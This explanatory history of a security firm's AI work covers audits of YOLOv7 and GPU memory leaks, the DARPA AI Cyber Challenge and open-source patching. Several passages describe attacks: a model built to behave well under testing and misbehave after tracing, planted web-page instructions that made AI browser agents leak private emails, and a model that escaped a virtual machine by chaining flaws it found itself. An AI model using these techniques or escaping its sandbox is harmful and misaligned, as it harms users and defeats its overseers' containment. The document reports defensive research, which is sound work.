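*YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) lists twelve findings: five of high severity, two medium, four low and one informational. The firm's blog post about the audit, *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (Trail of Bits, 2023), gives eleven vulnerabilities in its summary but twelve issues further down, and three medium findings instead of two. The audit report is the better source because it lists every finding.

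Several of the serious findings resembled the pickle problem. YOLOv7 stored models as pickles and also ran parts of its configuration files as Python code. Users often download these files from other people, so an attacker could use a tampered file to take over the computer that opened it.

YOLOv7 prepares a model for use by "tracing" it, which means running it on a sample input and recording the calculations. If the input determines which of two calculations the model runs, the recording keeps only the one that the sample triggered. The auditors also found an input for which the original and traced models gave different outputs. An attacker could therefore publish a model that behaves well when people test it and misbehaves only after they trace it.

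Crighton and colleagues concluded that the software was unsuitable for security-critical uses such as autonomous vehicles because of how it handled untrusted files and because it had no automated tests. They did not try to measure how often it fails to detect pedestrians, and they had no time to check every model component against the academic papers that described it. Even a perfect code review would not have revealed that failure rate because, as Khlaaf put it, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The threat model also covered no particular deployment, although the firm had recently argued that assessments should start from one.

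Trail of Bits acknowledged that YOLOv7 was an academic prototype not designed for such uses, but companies were using it anyway. YOLOv7's maintainers never replied to the firm's messages, and the problems were still unfixed when the firm published them in November 2023.

### LeftoverLocals

The practice's best-known discovery was that some graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the heavy arithmetic for AI models, leaked data between programs. Tyler Sorensen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found the flaw in summer 2023, just after joining the firm as a researcher. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* disclosed it on 16 January 2024.

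A GPU has many compute units, each with a small amount of fast "local" memory that programs take turns using. On the affected chips, nothing reliably cleared this memory between turns, so one program could read what another had left behind. Sorensen tested for this with two small programs. One filled the memory with a known number. The other, running separately, reported what it found there, and if that included the number, the chip was leaking data.

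In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) used the flaw to recover another user's chatbot conversation. Their test GPU, an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total. The chatbot's model had about 33 layers, so leaking all of this memory at each layer would expose about 181 MB, the firm's figure for each query. A language model normally runs through all its layers for every word or part of a word it writes, so a long answer could leak this amount many times over.

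About 80 MB of leaked model weights, the numbers set in training, were enough for the attacker to identify which public model the victim was using and download a full copy. The attacker then captured the input to the model's last layer, which was only about 4 KB and fitted entirely in local memory. The attacker combined this input with that layer's weights from the downloaded copy to get the next piece of the chatbot's answer. The recovered text had some repeated, missing or wrong words but was easy to follow.

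The researchers tested 11 devices from seven makers. By the time of disclosure, the position was:

| Maker | Affected? | Fixes by 16 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked |
| AMD | Yes | None yet; AMD was considering options |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | Some chips, according to Google | Fix released to customers in December 2023 |
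| Nvidia, Arm | No, according to the makers | None needed |
| Intel | No leak found in testing | None |

The attack worked only if the attacker was already running a program on the same machine and the victim was using a publicly available model. The firm thought the large cloud services were probably safe because they rarely let customers share a GPU. It found no way to attack from a web page. The researchers had also replaced part of the chatbot software with their own code, which left the last layer's whole input in local memory. They believed a more complicated attack would work on the original software but did not demonstrate one.

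SC Media attributed the leak figures to the researchers, so its coverage adds little independent support. The makers' fixes are stronger evidence that the flaw was real. Other researchers have since changed a model's behaviour by attacking GPU memory. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes University of Toronto research in which flipping a single bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

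### From Triton to AI browsers

Since LeftoverLocals, the firm has published more work on the software around models. Trail of Bits says it audited Gradio 5, a library for building web interfaces to machine learning models, for Hugging Face in 2024. In 2025 a newly hired engineer on a routine training exercise found two memory corruption bugs in Nvidia's Triton Inference Server, which runs models and sends their outputs to other programs. Both were the kind of bug that Cyberdyne had been built to find, and an attacker could reach them over a network.

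The firm also studied browsers in which an AI agent reads web pages and acts for the user. Ordinary browsers are designed to stop one website from reading a user's data on another. An agent can weaken that separation because it may read instructions planted on one page and follow them on a site where the user is logged in. Trail of Bits reported attacks on several of these browsers, ranging from spreading false information to leaking data between sites. In an audit of Perplexity's Comet browser, the firm found four ways to trick the AI assistant into giving away private emails.

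Khlaaf led the practice in 2023, and the last post Trail of Bits lists under her name is the LeftoverLocals disclosure. The firm's current page for the practice, *AI/ML Security*, does not name a head. It advertises training, reviews of the software and hardware used to build and run models, risk assessments that still use operational design domains, and evaluations of what models can do. The two-day training course dates from 2024, according to Trail of Bits' *Announcing AI/ML safety and security trainings*.

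The evaluations come closest to auditing a model's behaviour. They mainly compare a model's hacking and defensive skills with those of experts, novices using AI, and existing tools. Such a test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. A good result on security tasks is also weak evidence of how the same model would handle a skin cancer scan.

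The page lists four public AI audits, totalling 14 person-weeks. They cover safetensors, YOLOv7, OpenAI's OpenClaw and Google's Private AI Compute, with the last two dating from September 2026. The page leaves out the firm's work on Gradio and Comet, although the firm has written about both publicly.

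## Using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the month it opened its machine learning practice, Trail of Bits reported on an attempt to use AI in its audits of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. These audits are a large part of the firm's work. The project, Toucan, ran for four months and used Codex, an OpenAI model trained to read and write code. *Codex (and GPT-4) can’t beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023) explains why the firm gave it up.

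### Toucan

Toucan prompted Codex with chains of questions. To check who could take over a contract, the first question was whether any function could change the variable that names the owner. If Codex answered yes, the next questions were who could call that function, and then whether someone other than the current owner could. Toucan counted a yes to the last question as a finding.

This worked on short examples but much less well on real contracts. Toucan passed six of seven ownership tests, each under 50 lines. On eight programs of more than 300 lines, it reported 15 possible changes of owner, four of them false. Results were worse for integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it. Codex caught 10 of 11 small examples with one false alarm, but six of its 12 reports on five larger contracts were false. Minor changes to the small ownership tests usually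 made the prompt fail, and some of the test material may have been in Codex's training data.

Codex struggled mainly with reasoning. It could describe re-entrancy, an attack in which one contract calls back into another before the second has finished updating its records, but it could not reliably recognise the flaw in code. It often ignored comparisons such as "less than" and drew its conclusions from the names of functions and variables. It also tended to answer yes to yes-or-no questions. The firm also blamed the tools of the time, which gave its engineers no good way to tell whether one prompt was better than another.

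GPT-4 came out a few days before the firm published its post. Engineers tried some of the same tests on it by hand and found it considerably better than GPT-3.5, though still unable to follow re-entrancy across several functions. Codex and GPT-4 both failed an assessment that the firm sometimes uses in hiring. This assessment was the closest the post came to the contest with humans in its title, because the firm reported no trial in which auditors and Toucan reviewed the same contracts. The firm said that the work was not rigorous science and that it only wanted to decide whether to continue.

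Trail of Bits has since released a plugin that uses language models to label the values in a contract with units, so that a program can catch errors such as adding a price to a number of tokens. Against real audit findings it achieved 93% recall, compared with 50% for plain prompts. Recall is the share of real bugs found, so it doesn't measure false alarms, which made Toucan fail. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* describes a similar gap in its test of AI on smart contracts. When an agent reports a bug that human auditors did not, the graders cannot reliably tell whether it is real. The security company BlockSec reran that test with newer incidents and concluded that AI was not close to replacing human auditors, according to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026). That was in March 2026, and the models have improved since.

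### Buttercup's design

DARPA's second contest for cyber reasoning systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, began in 2023. The systems worked on the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, where the organisers had planted most of the flaws. In 2024, DARPA awarded Trail of Bits $1 million for the contest. The firm's system, Buttercup, then became one of seven finalists from a field of 42, and the firm received another $2 million to develop it for a year.

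The scoring favoured repair. *SoK* reports that an input proving a flaw earned one or two points, and a working patch three to six. A team could gain up to seven more by correctly linking its submissions about the same flaw, or lose as many by linking them wrongly. Late submissions lost up to half their value. The organisers also reduced a team's total for each challenge if many of its submissions were wrong, though this penalty was far gentler than the 2015 scoring rule. The published examples fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of correct submissions. At 90% accuracy a team lost almost nothing, at 50% about 6%, and at 40% about 13%.

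Buttercup used two ordinary fuzzers, libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java, and had language models write test inputs for them. A model read the harness to work out what kind of data it needed, then wrote a Python script to produce that data. If the fuzzer got stuck at a condition, a model could try to write an input that satisfied it. For example, if a program decompresses a file before reaching the faulty code, random changes to the compressed file will nearly always corrupt it, but a script can build the contents first and then compress them. Cyberdyne had used a symbolic executor to get past difficult conditions. Team Atlanta, the winner, was the only finalist that still used a form of symbolic execution.

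Another agent tried to write a crashing input directly, and Buttercup passed each attempt to the fuzzers. This avoided Toucan's weakness. A wrong guess did little harm because Buttercup ran each input to see whether the program crashed.

Four agents handled patching. One looked for the root cause, one chose a strategy, one wrote the patch, and the fourth examined failures at each step and suggested corrections. Buttercup then rebuilt the software, reran several crashing inputs and ran the project's own tests. It also worked out the smallest set of patches that covered all the known crashes, because duplicates counted against a team. Its engineers avoided the most powerful reasoning models because they believed cheaper ones were good enough if each task was narrow.

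### Second place

Buttercup came second in August 2025 and won $3 million, bringing the firm's total from the contest to $6 million. Trail of Bits (2025) reported that Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. The official scores are in Carney's slides from the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*.

| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
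| Final score | 392.76 | 219.35 | 210.68 |
| Correct submissions | 91.27% | 89.33% | 44.44% |
| Points lost for inaccuracy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 16.3 |
| Spending on language models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |
| Total spending | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |
| Cost per point | $263 | $181 | $151 |

The firm's cost figures are consistent with these scores. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 at $181 a point, which comes to about 219 points, and Team Atlanta spent $103,300 at $263 a point, which comes to about 393. Team Atlanta therefore spent $63,700 more for 173 more points, or about $367 for each extra point. Trail of Bits called its own efficiency remarkable, but Theori was more efficient. The figures cover only computing and model use during the final, not the engineers' time.

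Theori's RoboDuck gave language models much more freedom than Buttercup, which followed fixed steps and called a model only where conventional tools fell short. RoboDuck's agents proposed possible bugs, filtered them, and tried to prove and patch the ones that remained. Theori still spent about half as much on models as Trail of Bits, so a design can depend more on them without costing more. RoboDuck did better on Java, and Buttercup did better on C. Before the accuracy penalty, Theori led Trail of Bits by about 227 points to 220. It lost second place because of bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges, which reflects its submission strategy more than its agents' ability to find bugs.

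Before DARPA released the data, Trail of Bits believed that accuracy had been decisive. Accuracy does explain its margin over Theori, but *SoK* attributes most of the winner's 173-point lead over Trail of Bits to stability. Buttercup's score levelled off after the third of seven phases, probably because its disk filled up during a challenge built on Wireshark, a network analysis program. The challenge's 47 compiled harnesses needed about a terabyte of disk space. In 2015 the firm had prepared for a much larger failure, the loss of an entire data-centre region.

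*SoK* is the most thorough analysis of the contest, though some of its researchers came from Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, and others from a company that worked with the organisers. They ran plain fuzzing and simple patching agents on the same 63 flaws and found that each technique alone could handle about half. A system that did only these two things reliably would have finished in the top three. While it was working, Buttercup also found flaws that plain fuzzing missed, and it was the only system to deal correctly with a flaw in the video decoder dav1d that required a check for undefined behaviour.

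The firm claimed more than 90% accuracy, slightly above DARPA's figure of 89.33%. Its patches alone were 79.2% accurate. Since 19 patches were correct, that rate implies the firm submitted 24 and five were wrong.

### AI inside the firm

The contest forbade human help, but the firm's auditors can check whatever an AI system reports. On 31 March 2026 the newsletter tl;dr sec published *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)*, Dan Guido's account of reorganising the company around such tools. Guido wrote that only about 5% of staff had been on board a year earlier, and that the rest ranged from passively sceptical to actively resistant.

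He attributed the resistance mainly to psychology, such as experts' tendency to overrate their own judgement and to give up on a machine after seeing it make one mistake. The staff also had a more ordinary reason to doubt AI, because the firm had tried it on its own work with Toucan and found it unreliable.

Guido responded by making everyone use the same coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, and writing down which tools staff could use on clients' code. He introduced levels of AI proficiency, with consequences for people who stayed at the lowest level, and short hackathons in which agents worked without asking permission for each step. The firm also turned its auditors' knowledge into 201 "skills", written procedures for agents to follow. Some deal with a single kind of flaw, such as lost precision in a smart contract's arithmetic.

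Guido wrote that for certain clients, the firm went from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200. An auditor runs many AI agents over the code at once, then checks what they report. AI now first finds about 20% of all the bugs the firm reports to clients.

Neither figure comes with the number of false alarms, the hours auditors spent checking or a breakdown by severity. The unit is also unclear, because the title of Guido's talk in Handelman's *[un]prompted 2026* (2026) gives 200 bugs a week per engineer, but the written version doesn't say how many auditors produced them.

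Together, the two figures suggest that 200-bug weeks were rare. Suppose an ordinary week of auditing yields 15 bugs, all found by people, and an exceptional week yields 185 more, all found by AI and reported to the client. AI would then account for 20% of the total if about one week in fifty were exceptional. If AI also found bugs in ordinary weeks, exceptional weeks would be even rarer. They could be more common if auditors discarded many of the 200 bugs before writing their reports, but then the figure of 200 would mean less.

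Guido left open how this would affect the business. Consultants charge for time, and he expected the firm to change how it scopes and prices audits within 6 to 12 months. He also called prompt injection, in which an agent takes new instructions from text it is reviewing, an existential question for using AI on clients' code.

### Patch the Planet

On 22 June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits announced a programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the opening phase. Its engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialised for security work, through an OpenAI coding agent also called Codex.

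Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that the first week's public results were 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 issues filed across 19 projects. Maintainers had already merged 37 of the pull requests, some of which added tests, scanning tools or features that maintainers had wanted rather than fixing vulnerabilities. The firm mentioned hundreds of bugs in all, most of them still private.

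The firm concluded that finding bugs now took less work than confirming they were real, judging their severity and writing patches that maintainers would accept. The models still produced many false positives, and without guidance they tended to rate everything as critical. Engineers therefore reproduced and reviewed every security finding before sending it on. Documents defining what a project counts as a vulnerability helped a great deal, most noticeably for the Python cryptography library pyca.

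The Ethereum Foundation, which has used many agents on one target, reached a similar view. Its *Triage is the product* (2026) advises readers to count the reports that turn out to be real rather than the candidates an agent produces. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic's comparable project had found many vulnerabilities but that almost none had patches.

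Patch the Planet has done better than that, but it has a backlog too. By early November 2026, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* listed 2,055 reported issues across 72 codebases. The programme had produced patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 472, or 23% of all reported issues. That left 1,376 issues without a patch. The page also quotes praise from maintainers, one of whom said the programme found nine new vulnerabilities in four days in a project that had paid for an audit the year before. The firm chose the comments and left out the names, so they are weak evidence of how the average project fared.

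### How good are the patches?

*SoK* had already shown why automated tests are not enough. Between 38% and 46% of the patches from two simple agents passed every automated check and were still wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. In August, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that models given partly wrong initial information fixed the flaw without causing other harm only 26% of the time.

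Trail of Bits called that benchmark misleading. A polemical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, fairly criticizes the study for having no human baseline. Other evidence suggests that the agents are improving. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) retested them on flaws from DARPA's final and found steady progress since 2025.

Trail of Bits then examined its own patches. In October 2026 it reported 21 regressions (new defects in things that had worked before) among more than 130 merged pull requests written by its engineers, or about one for every six. Sixteen affected how the software functioned, four affected its builds or tests, and one affected its speed. None broke a security protection. Both the firm's engineers and the projects' maintainers had approved these patches, whereas 1Password tested what models produced on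 their own, so the two rates are not comparable. The firm warned that each run of its agents turned up different candidates, so the search may have missed some regressions.

Trail of Bits turned the lessons into two plugins, one for writing patches and one for finding regressions. On the pull requests the company had reviewed, the regression plugin produced 25% fewer false alarms than an agent with a one-line prompt. It did this by requiring stronger evidence, which also left some known regressions unconfirmed.

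### A second look at zlib

One of the programme's first targets was zlib, the compression library that Cyberdyne had tested in 2016. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes how engineers gave the model a class of dangerous bugs to look for but no method. The model built a fuzzing setup rather than start by reading the source, which many people had already reviewed. It wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points, took starting inputs from existing tests, and compiled zlib with checks that expose memory errors and undefined behaviour. It also compiled variants of the library to reach code that the default build leaves out.

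Its most productive harness dealt with compressed files. A program sometimes has to stop partway through and resume later because the operating system can't accept more data for the moment. The harness deliberately created these interruptions, which put the compression library zlib into legitimate states that random data would not produce. The model found bugs in those states.

Cyberdyne found no memory-safety bugs in 2016, but its four handwritten harnesses never reached the file infback.c. The 2026 campaign reached that file through the function inflateBack and also tested add-on programs outside the core library. An early crash in inflateBack required a set-up that real programs would almost never have, so the model recorded it as unreachable and continued.

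More entry points don't prove better coverage, though. The 2016 auditors published the share of each file's code they had run, but the firm gave no such figures for 2026 and withheld the harnesses and findings until zlib's developers could fix the problems. The two campaigns also tested versions of zlib about ten years apart.

The firm estimated that one of its fuzzing experts would have needed two to three weeks for the same work. It said the model had completed the campaign without close guidance, but according to OpenAI, engineers ran the model repeatedly and refined the prompts as they went. The firm also credited strict rules about what counted as a reportable bug, which take expertise to write. The need for this expertise qualifies the firm's claim that the skill barrier protecting software from casual attackers is mostly gone, though a later experiment supports the broader worry. The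 firm asked a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to break out of a virtual machine, the sealed environment in which people often run agents. The model escaped three times, the last time by combining three previously unknown flaws that it had found itself.

### The Miden audit and the Linux backlog

In September 2026 Trail of Bits described its audit of Miden's zkVM, a virtual machine that produces a mathematical proof that it ran a program correctly. Others can check the proof without rerunning the program, so a flaw in the machine could let someone prove a false result. Over six months, the auditors used AI agents to build custom tools and formal models, which describe how a system should behave precisely enough for software to check. They could do this before the code review began, and according to the firm it helped them find real issues. Unlike Toucan, which used a model to judge the code, this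 audit used agents to build tools whose results could be tested.

The newest work brings existing fixes to older versions of Linux. Most people run these older, stable versions, which often never receive fixes made in the latest one. Engineers have been using Codex to find the missing fixes and adapt them to the older code, a job called backporting. A simple case now takes about 30 minutes of human attention and a harder one about three hours, not counting regression tests or the maintainers' review. By 29 October 2026 the project had helped deliver fixes for 149 known vulnerabilities to stable versions of the Linux kernel. It began with the easiest fixes, which already worked on the older code but which nobody had applied. In September the oldest supported version still lacked fixes for 2,006 known vulnerabilities.
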